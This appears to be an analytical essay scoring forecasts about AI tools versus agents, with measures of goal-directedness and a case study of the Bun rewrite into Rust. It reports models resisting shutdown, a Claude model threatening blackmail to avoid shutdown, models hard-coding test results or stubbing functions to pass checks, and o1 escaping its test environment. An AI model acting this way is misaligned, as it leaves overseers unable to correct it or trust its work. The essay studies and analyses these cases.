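A scorer can check whether a system is sold as an agent by reading its advertising, whether it runs in a loop by reading its code, and whether it was trained on outcomes by reading the developer's account, if there is one. Nobody publishes a comparable record of whether a system has goals, so a scorer has to infer them from its behaviour or internal activity. A habit or an instruction can often explain the same behaviour.

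It is hard to tell whether a system has goals partly because, as Karnofsky noted, an observer can fit a goal to any set of actions. A stone in a field, for example, behaves as if its overriding goal were to lie still. If fitting a goal to behaviour after the fact were enough, everything would have goals and the fourth sense of "agent" would exclude nothing.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter test, the intentional stance. An observer may treat a system as having goals to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system does. Physics already predicts that the stone will stay put, so assuming that it wants to lie still doesn't improve the prediction. But someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it is trying to win. For Dennett, this predictive success is enough to justify treating the program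 as having a goal. Internal goal-directedness requires more, because something inside the system must represent the goal.

### How much does a goal help to predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The observer picks a candidate goal, predicts how a system pursuing it would behave, and compares the prediction's accuracy with that of random guessing. Since a system can pursue a goal badly, the observer considers predictions for every level of competence, assuming as little else as possible, and keeps the one that best fits the system's behavior. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is the average of log *q* − log(1/*n*), where *q* is the probability this prediction gave to the action the system took.

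Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9, so the average of log *q* is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1, or −0.325. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

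| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.02 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.64 | 92% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 100% |

The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for the goal. If a mouse that chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time gets nine of ten choices right, that record is about 40 times as probable under the best goal-based prediction as under random guessing.

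But a scorer who needs a yes or no must choose a cut-off. Half the maximum would admit the 90 per cent mouse and exclude the 80 per cent one, but there is no mathematical reason to choose half over any other fraction. The scorer must also decide how many choices to include, because the maximum rises with each one. Even a high cut-off would admit simple devices such as a thermostat, which gets the maximum score if it always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one.

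Karnofsky's problem arises again when the observer decides what the goal is about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the top score if the goal may refer to its own actions. The goal therefore has to concern the effects of those actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, so they think scoring a language model against the text it writes would be uninformative. An observer who overlooks the effect that matters will get a score that is too low.

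The score also covers only the circumstances in which someone observed the system. To distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that follows a fixed routine, an observer has to block its usual way of reaching the outcome and see whether it tries another.

### Tests of language models

A system that fails at a task may have been pursuing it but lacked the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. The score is (*R* − *R*₀)/(*R*c − *R*₀), where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*c is the result the model would get by fully using the skills it shows elsewhere.

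One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres, and a model measures blocks well enough that it could average 17, but its towers average 16.5. It would score (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks. A model could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. The researchers first tested measurement alone by asking each model to estimate one block's height. Other tasks required building two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

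Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in building a tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor tower from the single readings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to using their full abilities that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance but didn't close the gap. These results resemble Addison's 2023 observation that models seemed to have much more ability than initiative.

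The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score probably reflects something stable about each one. But the newest model dates from early 2025, and the experiments tested only goals given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore mean that a model had no strong goal or that a different goal interfered.

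In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour, to learn more than behaviour alone can show. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square through grids written as text. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model following a simple habit such as usually going right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in all 100 runs.

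When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which held a useless key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A habit explains this behaviour as well as a second goal does.

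Arghal and colleagues then built probes, small networks trained to read facts from a model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned about its move, the better probe identified the contents of around 70 per cent of squares and usually placed the goal near its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the map the probe produced. Some of these matches are probably luck, since there were only four directions and often more than one led towards the goal. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

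The model had a rough internal map of the goal's position, and its moves mostly fitted the map. Internal goal-directedness also requires the map to cause the moves. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to represent a different position, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, at certain places in the text. Altering single layers had no effect at the places they tested. The researchers regard the causal link as an open question.

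Larger models can also act as if they had a goal when they have none. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes tests of five models in a simulated household, including situations in which a model had no intelligible task. In those situations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of its responses when the surroundings suggested a next step, such as putting a book it was holding on a shelf, but in only 28.9 per cent when they left a choice open. Acting may be a reasonable guess at what a user wants, but an observer who saw only the model shelving the book would credit it with a goal that nobody had given it.

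### Why did models resist shutdown?

People rarely tell a system to stay switched on, so a model that tried to stay on against orders would be better evidence of a goal of its own. Some prominent people think this has already happened. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari said at Davos that "AI agents can acquire the will to survive", and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, agrees.

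The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the fullest version, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told each one partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

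Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, explains resistance to shutdown as a result of unclear instructions, because the user had told the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. Without advance warning, Gemini accepted the shutdown at once in 7 per cent of runs. With a warning and an instruction to comply, it did so in 84 per cent. When the team specified that shutdown came before everything else and explained how to comply, the figure rose to 100 per cent, and it stayed there when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clarified instructions.

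The team also ran a version in which the shutdown came only after the model submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This control helps a scorer tell whether a model treats staying on as a goal or only as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can hide this difference. If a system can affect its target only through some intermediate condition, it will score at least as high for pursuing that condition as for pursuing the target. Removing the task shows whether the system still pursues the condition, and these models did not try to stay on.

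The team acknowledges that the control can't rule out a mild preference for staying on that gives way to any clear order. Gemini may also not have believed the threat. In a third of the original version's runs where it didn't comply immediately, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

A reader objected that "ambiguity" missed the point. The model had apparently worked out that being switched off would interfere with its task, and people have long worried about this kind of reasoning because it applies to almost any task. The reader argued that clear instructions can block a behaviour somebody has anticipated, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. One of the investigators replied that instruction-following and the fact that a switched-off model can't finish its maths were enough to explain the results, so the results gave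 no extra support to the idea that training had produced a general drive to survive. The reader answered that no separate drive was needed, since a model that reasons this way about enough tasks will resist shutdown in general.

They agreed that the task caused the behaviour, so the experiments are decent evidence that some models pursue an assigned goal by means nobody approved, but very weak evidence of a wish to survive. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues tested only one kind of task, in which no model could do serious harm, and that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from one model.

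Agents also went beyond what their developers had authorised in several incidents in 2026. METR concluded in August that the agents in one incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored.

### Does training for effectiveness produce drive?

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people expect AI to have drives because every intelligence they have known evolved. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an animal that doesn't preserve itself leaves no descendants. Developers select weights, designs and training methods by how well they perform tasks, and this selection doesn't depend on a particular system surviving. He compares it to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which people have made more useful and less fit for the wild. He thinks the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody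 gives it a task or role.

Drexler also criticises the common argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek survival and resources, since these help with almost any goal. He points out that this holds only for systems that act on final goals, and that people often leave out this condition. A system could reason about goals and write an excellent plan without any tendency to carry it out.

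He allows that reinforcement learning in an interactive setting, imitation of people, designs that maintain a goal over time, and commercial pressure could each produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. He writes that even reinforcement learning that trains a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

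With these exceptions, Drexler's claim is weaker than the one in his title. By late 2026, leading developers were using reinforcement learning heavily and running their models in long loops with tools, so at least one of the exceptions had become ordinary practice. Drexler can still be right that nothing forces developers to build systems with lasting goals, but a scorer has to judge the systems they built.

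Nate Soares of MIRI argued the other side in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), a reply to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much. He argues that something goes wrong in nearly every long task, so a system that finishes must keep finding ways around obstacles and back towards its target. He calls this persistence wanting "in the behaviorist sense". Developers who train systems to be effective on long tasks will therefore produce this drive whether or not they intend to, a point he calls "almost tautological".

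In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares build on this idea. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a critical post on a computer science blog, summarises them as saying that people can reason about an advanced AI as though it had desires, even if it has none, a view close to the intentional stance.

If wanting just means persistence, METR's time horizons already measure it roughly, and the models of 2026 want much more than those of 2023. Drexler could accept this, because it leaves open what inside a model produces the persistence and whether the persistence continues after the task. Soares also argues, and this is not true by definition, that a system may come to want something other than what its training rewarded. The book's warning depends on this claim, since a system that wanted only what people had asked for would be much less dangerous. GPT-OSS-20B's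 detours for useless keys are a small, harmless hint of how an association learned in training can compete with the stated goal. They don't show that a model will plan around such an association or defend it.

*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a copy of the post with its discussion, narrows the disagreement further. One participant said he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. Another replied that this didn't show he could plan it without wanting anything at all. He would presumably still want to answer the question. So planning may need a goal, but the goal can be as modest as giving a good answer and can end once the answer is given. In the discussion, Soares's side also concedes that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold tries to give them some.

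### When the assignment ends

While a system is working on a task, it may be impossible to tell an assigned goal from one of the system's own. A comment on Karnofsky's 2012 post, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, asked how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal. The difference shows up when the order is completed, cancelled or reversed. If an agent repairs a shop's website and then deletes it when the owner asks, the agent had no lasting goal of keeping the shop online.

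The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks "goal" covers two very different things, the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets that depend on a system's context. He observes that language models left without a question will "just sit there". This is true of a model alone, but a scaffold can call the model every minute, which would keep it active without giving it any new goals.

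Most agents in 2026 seem to fit Boudry's second kind. *Agents in the Large* (2026) says typical language agents are organised around a limited objective that also determines when the task is complete, even if they keep memories between tasks. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that most current systems don't maintain stable goals across interactions. A developer could change this quite easily by having the scaffold give every new session the same goal, but that would be a standing assignment rather than the system's own goal.

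A better place to look for goals is in what developers train into the weights. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a model that refuses to help make a poison will refuse for thousands of users who never asked it to be careful. Something in the model therefore persists from one assignment to the next. It could be a rule, such as "decline requests of this kind", or a goal, such as preventing poisonings. A model with only the rule would refuse and do nothing more, while one with the goal might also warn somebody or secretly alter the recipe so that it fails. A scorer should look for unprompted steps like these, taken by different means in different situations.

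*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale, from a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, for how well a system keeps a goal. A system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and 2 if it keeps the goal within one context or for a short time. It scores 3 if it keeps the goal despite distractions, and 4 if it forms lasting policies that carry over to new contexts. A scorer who cares only about assigned goals could set the cut-off at 2, which many current agents probably reach. A scorer looking for goals that outlast the assignment would need a 4 and evidence that the goal didn't come from the prompt. None of the experiments above gives good evidence of such goals.

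### A model playing a character

Habryka took Sydney's pleading as a sign that language models were agentic, but a model can write convincingly for a character with goals without meeting any of the other three definitions. Suppose someone gives a base model the opening of a novel about a smuggler who must reach port before dawn. In the continuation, the smuggler tries to bribe a guard, then hides under fishing nets when that fails. The model isn't sold as an agent, has no tools, and has had no reinforcement learning.

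The intentional stance works very well here, because a reader can predict the next page by asking what the smuggler wants. The model presumably represents her aim in some form, or the story wouldn't stay consistent. But if the story opened with her hoping to get caught, the same model would have her wave a lantern at the guards. It would write towards either goal, so the goal belongs to the character and lasts only as long as the text supports it.

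Drexler calls the general phenomenon mimicry. Models learn from the writing of people who value their lives and seek power, and can reproduce those patterns in contexts that prompt them. He considers such patterns easier to change than an evolved drive.

It is often hard to tell from a transcript whether a model is only playing a part. Thorstad recounts a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model may have been continuing a familiar plot, or it may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to something it was pursuing. It could have written the same threat for either reason, and if a scaffold had sent the threat to a real supervisor, he would have been blackmailed regardless of the reason.

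A scorer can discount goals that disappear when the scene changes, as the smuggler's do. It is much harder to discount any goals the helpful assistant has, because developers train the model to play that character in nearly every conversation. If the assistant had goals beyond its users' requests, they would be present almost whenever the model ran, so it would hardly matter to the score that they belonged to a character.

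## How does the verdict on each forecast change with the sense of "agent"?

In May 2026, a programmer named Jarred Sumner had copies of Claude translate Bun, a large piece of software, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. This could be cited as proof that agents have arrived, or as an example of a person using a very good tool. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives enough detail to judge the case under all four senses of "agent".

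The software was Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Sumner had written the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't released yet.

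### Eleven days at Bun

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then he ran about 50 "dynamic workflows", a feature of Claude Code that organises many copies of the model. Typically one copy wrote or repaired code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once.

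They translated 535,496 lines of Zig, but none of the new code worked at first. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged the new code. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The rewrite broke 19 things that he knows of, all since fixed.

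Nearly all of this comes from Sumner's own account. Willison checked one part by searching the Claude Code program on his computer. He found the names of 563 Rust files in it, so Anthropic does ship the new version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* retells the steps, but it draws on Sumner's post and reports about 1,600 compiler errors, a tenth of his figure.

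The case easily passes the product-label test. Sumner, who works for the seller, refers to "adversarial review agents", and Willison calls the project "agentic engineering".

It also passes the loop test, but only within each step. Sumner's workflows set the order of writing, reviewing and correcting in advance, so they are also workflows in Schluntz and Zhang's sense. Within a step, though, a copy of Claude chose its own actions. About two minutes into the main run, one copy set aside unfinished changes in a folder that all the copies shared, and another threw changes away. Nobody had planned that, and Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid it.

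Sumner couldn't have approved each step. The copies saved 6,502 batches of changes, and reviewing each for one minute would have taken about 108 hours, or more than 13 working days. Instead, he watched the output, changed the workflows when something went wrong, read "a lot of the code", and decided whether to use the result.

Much less is known about the effect of outcome training. Anthropic almost certainly used reinforcement learning on this model, as leading developers do, but nobody attempted the same job with a model that had only learned to predict. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, which removed the errors without doing the work. This looks like the result of training that selects for measured success, but Claude may have just taken a vague request literally.

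Sumner says that the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", while the Claude that reviewed it "wants to find issues in the code". Both were copies of one model, so their opposite aims probably came from the roles he gave them. There could be some further goal behind both aims, but nobody tested for one.

Each forecaster could cite this case as support. Gwern can point to the thousands of steps that nobody approved, and Karnofsky can point to the person who pressed the merge button. Drexler can say that the work consisted of small, bounded jobs with critics built in. Barak can say that one large model with fixed weights supplied the intelligence and the workflows put it to use.

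### The verdicts at the end of 2026

The table below scores each forecast as though its author had meant "agent" in the sense named at the top of the column. Bold marks the sense or senses closest to the author's wording. "Mixed" means that one substantial part of the claim has held and another has failed. "Unresolved" means that we can't tell from the evidence whether the claim has held. Karnofsky's forecast was about AGI, but for now his row covers the leading systems of late 2026.

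| Forecast | Product label | Loop with tools | Outcome-trained policy | Internal goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: tools are the default picture | Mixed | **Mixed** | Contradicted | **Unresolved** |
| Gwern: people will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse | Mixed | **Borne out, in software work** | Borne out | Unresolved |
| Gwern: agents will be more intelligent | Unresolved | Borne out | **Borne out** | Unresolved |
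| Drexler: narrow services will win out | Mixed | Mixed | Contradicted | **Mixed** |
| Barak: predictors do the heavy work and agents specialise | Unresolved | Borne out | **Mixed** | Unresolved |

If "agent" means a product labelled as one, the forecasters get nearly the same verdict. Sellers promote agents, but more organisations have scaled chatbots than agents, so everyone who forecast which kind of product would win gets a verdict of "mixed". The label is also no evidence of how intelligent a system is or where its intelligence came from.

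**Karnofsky** was right that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out. The same model can answer a question in a chat window or edit files in Claude Code. He overestimated how reluctant people would be to add the second step, at least in programming, where many people run Claude Code with permission checks switched off. For the loop cell, "mixed" seems fairer than "contradicted", which would reflect only the most advanced uses. Asking a chatbot a question and reading its answer is still a very common way to use these models.

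His claim about goals is harder to score. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Karnofsky wrote that a tool AGI would have "no driving utility function of any kind" and that there was no reason to expect "intentional trickery" from it. The experiments on shutdown and navigation found no good evidence of lasting goals, which supports his claim. But a model may not need a lasting goal to mislead people. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites users who said Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written expected test results straight into their code and hidden where it did so. Users' complaints are weak evidence of intent, but Anthropic had also documented this kind of cheating.

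**Gwern's economic claim** applies only where agents aren't considerably worse than tools. In software, agents mostly meet that condition, and programmers have responded as he expected, by approving fewer individual steps. In other fields, there is too little evidence to show either that people prefer agents or that they have rejected agents that are as good as tools.

If "agent" means an outcome-trained policy, Gwern can cite a much older case. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a system that learned by reinforcement from what happened after its recommendations. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who called it YouTube's "largest single launch improvement" in two years. The switch counts as an agent replacing a tool in this sense, but both systems are tools under Karnofsky's definition because they only displayed videos for people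 to choose from.

The evidence for **Gwern's intelligence claim** is strongest for outcome training, which his claim was about, and comes from comparing a model before and after that training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The Bun case adds some evidence about loops. Sumner had forbidden the copies to run the compiler while they wrote the first draft, and none of the draft worked, although two reviewers had read every line. It became a working program only once the copies could compile the code, run it and respond to the results. This isn't a controlled comparison, and a person could have supplied the same information by pasting each error message into a chat window, though nobody would have done that for 16,000 errors.

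**Barak** does better under the loop sense than under his own. Auto-GPT's basic loop in 2023 was much like today's, and it mostly failed. Scaffolds have improved since, but most of the gain probably came from better models, which fits his picture of a large static model with a light layer on top. He gets only "mixed" on outcome training because the layer he pictured as light produced much of the gain in reasoning.

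### Did Drexler's services win?

Drexler thinks events have roughly matched his forecast. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the start of 2026, reviews two years of his essays and states that systems made of many components have become dominant. He writes that "agentic" workflows "organize task-focused behavior rather than autonomous goal-pursuit", and that his framework predicted this direction.

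He compares such systems to the institutions that run large projects. Several models propose competing plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with set budgets, while critics and monitors look for problems. He argues that an assignment that ends on time and within budget gives a system no reason to gather endless resources. He also thinks collusion is unlikely when some components are assigned to find fault with others.

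Sumner's project fits this description closely, including its use of reviewers who saw only the changes and none of the writer's reasoning. But Drexler wants diverse components, and the writers and reviewers at Bun were all copies of Claude, so they may have shared blind spots. Some of the 19 regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. A reviewer with the same habits as the writer could miss that kind of mistake, though human reviewers miss them too.

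*Aren't AIs just tools?* reaches the opposite verdict, but it shifts between senses of "agent". It cites company labels, such as Microsoft's "age of AI agents" and similar slogans from xAI and Google. It argues that training for effectiveness makes models more driven, and it offers METR's measurements of longer tasks as evidence of initiative. It also recounts how OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Together these make a decent case that the systems are more than passive calculators, but none shows that a system pursues broad, long-range goals of its own, which is what Drexler meant by an agent.

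In Drexler's own sense of "agent", half of his forecast has held so far. Companies sell systems that complete assignments, and nobody has built a successful business on a system that sets its own long-range aims. The other half, that *narrow* services would win, has done badly. The leading products run on a few very general models, and the one that translated Bun can also draft a contract or plan a holiday. Drexler could answer that each copy of the model working on Bun had a narrow role, and that a role is a service. That description is reasonable, but it makes the forecast much easier to satisfy, because any worker with a defined role would count as a narrow service.

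His forecast would fail outright if "agent" meant an outcome-trained policy, since such models now lead the market. This would be unfair to him, because he accepts in his review that systems learn goal-directed behaviour partly from "task-oriented RL", and he never forecast that services would not use it.

Someone could also object to scoring Drexler at all. He writes that his work "is not an exercise in prediction" and that "predictions and odds are for spectators". *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a longtime admirer, agrees that his writing isn't a straight prediction of how people will build AI. It adds that he says little about when people would want agents even if powerful non-agentic systems were available. Gwern's economic forecast addresses that question. But the 2019 report, as Gwern summarises it, claims that narrow services will win out economically, and that claim can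 turn out false. If Drexler takes credit for anticipating the way AI has developed, it is fair to count the parts that went differently.

### Scoring at the end of 2023

The scoring date matters because most of the evidence on working loops is less than two years old. The next table scores each forecast at two dates, using the sense of "agent" in each author's own text, with execution as the sense for Karnofsky.

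| Forecast | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's default picture | Borne out | Mixed |
| Gwern's economic claim | Unresolved | Borne out, in software work |
| Gwern's intelligence claim | Unresolved | Borne out |
| Drexler's services | Mixed | Mixed |
| Barak's specialisation | Borne out | Mixed |

At the end of 2023, people used the best language models mainly by asking questions and reading the answers, as Karnofsky had pictured. Gwern's forecast wasn't wrong at that point, because Auto-GPT and its imitators were considerably worse than a person with a chatbot, and the forecast made an exception for such cases. Reinforcement learning had produced superhuman Go programs, but developers used it on language models mostly to make their answers more acceptable. Barak had only just published his view, so in 2023 it was more a description of GPT-3.5 than a forecast. The verdict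 on Drexler's forecast stays the same because GPT-4 was already a very general model without evident goals.

Some people in 2023 instead scored the forecasts by where AI seemed to be heading. One reader who replied to Ben_West credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction "seems to be winning out in the end" because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. That was a good guess about the next three years, but a scorer who counts it as an outcome is using one forecast to grade another.

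The change was quick enough that Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, reversed his view within months. In October 2025, he said that people should talk about a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he later concluded that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that December. Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) puts the turning point for programming a month earlier. Both used "agent" to mean a loop that works well enough to rely on. Someone who scored Gwern's economic claim in September 2025 and again in March 2026 could have reached different verdicts without changing any definitions.

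### What would it mean to outcompete a tool?

Gwern writes that people who use agents will be able to "outcompete" people who use tools. This could mean that agents do better work, that they gain a larger share of use, or that they replace whatever people used before.

Agents clearly perform better than chatbots at long programming tasks. A chatbot that answers one question at a time can't take on the Bun project unless a person does most of the work of running it. Chatbots are still well ahead on share in McKinsey's survey, though measuring share by money might favour agents more.

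Displacement is the most demanding standard. The computer scientist Cal Newport applies something close to it in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, whose title echoes a hope that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed that January. Newport is unimpressed by a report, passed on by the educator Sal Khan, that agents were "capable" of replacing 80 per cent of the staff at a call centre. If the report is accurate, those agents would meet the performance standard, but they would not meet the displacement standard until the call centre gave them the work.

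Newport and Gwern don't necessarily disagree. Gwern forecast that people would prefer agents to tools, which can happen without anyone losing a job. In the Bun case, agents did a rewrite that Sumner valued at three engineer-years. They didn't take that work from engineers, since Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite by hand and would realistically have gone on fixing bugs one at a time.

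Gwern forecast that people will systematically *prefer* agents, and the measure that best fits that wording is agents' share of use among people who could use either an agent or a tool. By that measure, the Claude Code figures strongly support his forecast. The McKinsey figures are weaker evidence, because many of the firms that scaled chatbots may not have had an agent that could do the same job.

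### Can anyone score a forecast about AGI yet?

Unlike the other forecasts, Karnofsky's falls due only with the first AGI, and people disagree about whether it exists yet.

According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), some technology commenters on X came to agree in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived. By AGI they meant programs that match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks, and a series of updates to Claude Code had convinced them. Anyone who agrees with them can already score Karnofsky's forecast as wrong, because the first AGI would be a system that edits files and runs commands with little supervision, and so executes the actions it has chosen.

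By Tallinn's 2011 definition, which required outperforming the best human teams, AGI hasn't arrived, so the forecast is unresolved. A different definition could change that verdict even though the facts about Claude Code would be the same.

The definition of AGI can also decide the result in advance. If AGI has to do most economically valuable work, a system that only displays answers will have trouble qualifying, because so much paid work consists of doing things. The first AGI would then be an agent almost by definition. If AGI only had to pass the hardest examinations, a chatbot could be the first AGI and Karnofsky might win. A fair definition has to leave both outcomes possible. For instance, the test for AGI could be whether a system can work out *how* to do nearly any job as well as an expert, with a separate test for whether it carries out the work.

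A scorer can still use the evidence available before then. The systems of 2026 weaken Karnofsky's case for tools as the default, but they don't settle what the first AGI will be like. The "mixed" in his row is therefore provisional, and the strict verdict on the forecast as he wrote it is "unresolved".

### What the forecasters say now

Gwern has scored his own forecast, though mostly before the recent evidence. In late 2021, in a forum discussion of Karnofsky's post, he wrote that his rebuttal still basically stood. His main evidence was that he had predicted promises to keep people in control of drones would soon collapse, and he thought the Pentagon had by then retreated from them. By "agent" he meant a system that acts without a person's authorisation, as in his economic argument. He also said that scaling had shown the line between tools and agents to be blurry, and that agency was hard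 to keep out of any capable system. This is a different claim from saying that agents beat tools, because if nearly every capable system has some agency, there are hardly any tools left to compare with agents.

In July 2025 Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, though he put the odds of things going well at roughly even. His remarks suggest that he doesn't expect AGI to be a safe tool like Google Maps by default. But they concern risk in general, and someone could be just as worried about people misusing tools.

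OpenAI has revived the word "tool". *What Is Anthropic*, a commentary on the two companies, reports that OpenAI has been contrasting its models with Claude by calling them tools that do what users tell them, without opinions or preferences. The commentary disputes this. OpenAI also calls its systems agents and publishes how much research they complete. The two descriptions are compatible if "agent" means a model that uses tools in a loop and "tool" means something without goals of its own. The sales pitch is also slight evidence about demand, since OpenAI evidently thinks some customers want a system that acts for them without having its own goals.

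### Does choosing the sense afterwards let everyone win?

In the table of verdicts, neither Karnofsky nor Drexler gets "borne out" under any sense of "agent", but changing the sense can move them from "contradicted" to "mixed" or "unresolved". Letting their supporters choose the sense after the results are in therefore seems to do more to help them avoid a bad verdict than to get them a good one.

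Reclassifying particular systems is riskier. Gwern suggests in a footnote that Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool, may be a "secret agent". Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, he argues, so the whole system acts on the world and adapts to the results. This is partly right as an account of how companies shape products. But if Google Maps is an agent, Karnofsky's forecast had already failed when he made it, because his own example of a tool wouldn't count as one.

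A scorer should first judge each forecast by the sense of "agent" the forecaster used, and treat the other columns as answers to different questions. A forecaster who defined a tool as something that displays its calculation shouldn't be marked wrong because of how developers trained the system. He should get credit for a later discovery that the system has no lasting goals only if he forecast that too. Karnofsky did, so he gets two verdicts, and a scorer should report both rather than let his supporters or critics choose one.

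Gwern's text needs the same treatment, and he loses some credit as a result. His summary describes agents as reinforcement-learning systems that "act on their own and meta-learn", meaning roughly that they learn how to learn. The coding agents of 2026 are trained by reinforcement learning and act on their own, but they meta-learn only loosely, since their weights normally stay fixed while they work. At Bun, the copies of Claude stopped writing empty placeholders because Sumner had a new rule added for the reviewers, and a copy working without that rule could make the same mistake again. The two "borne out" verdicts in Gwern's own columns are for systems that act and that developers trained on outcomes. His larger picture of agents that also choose their own training data and redesign themselves remains unresolved.

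## What resolution criteria would have made the forecasts checkable?

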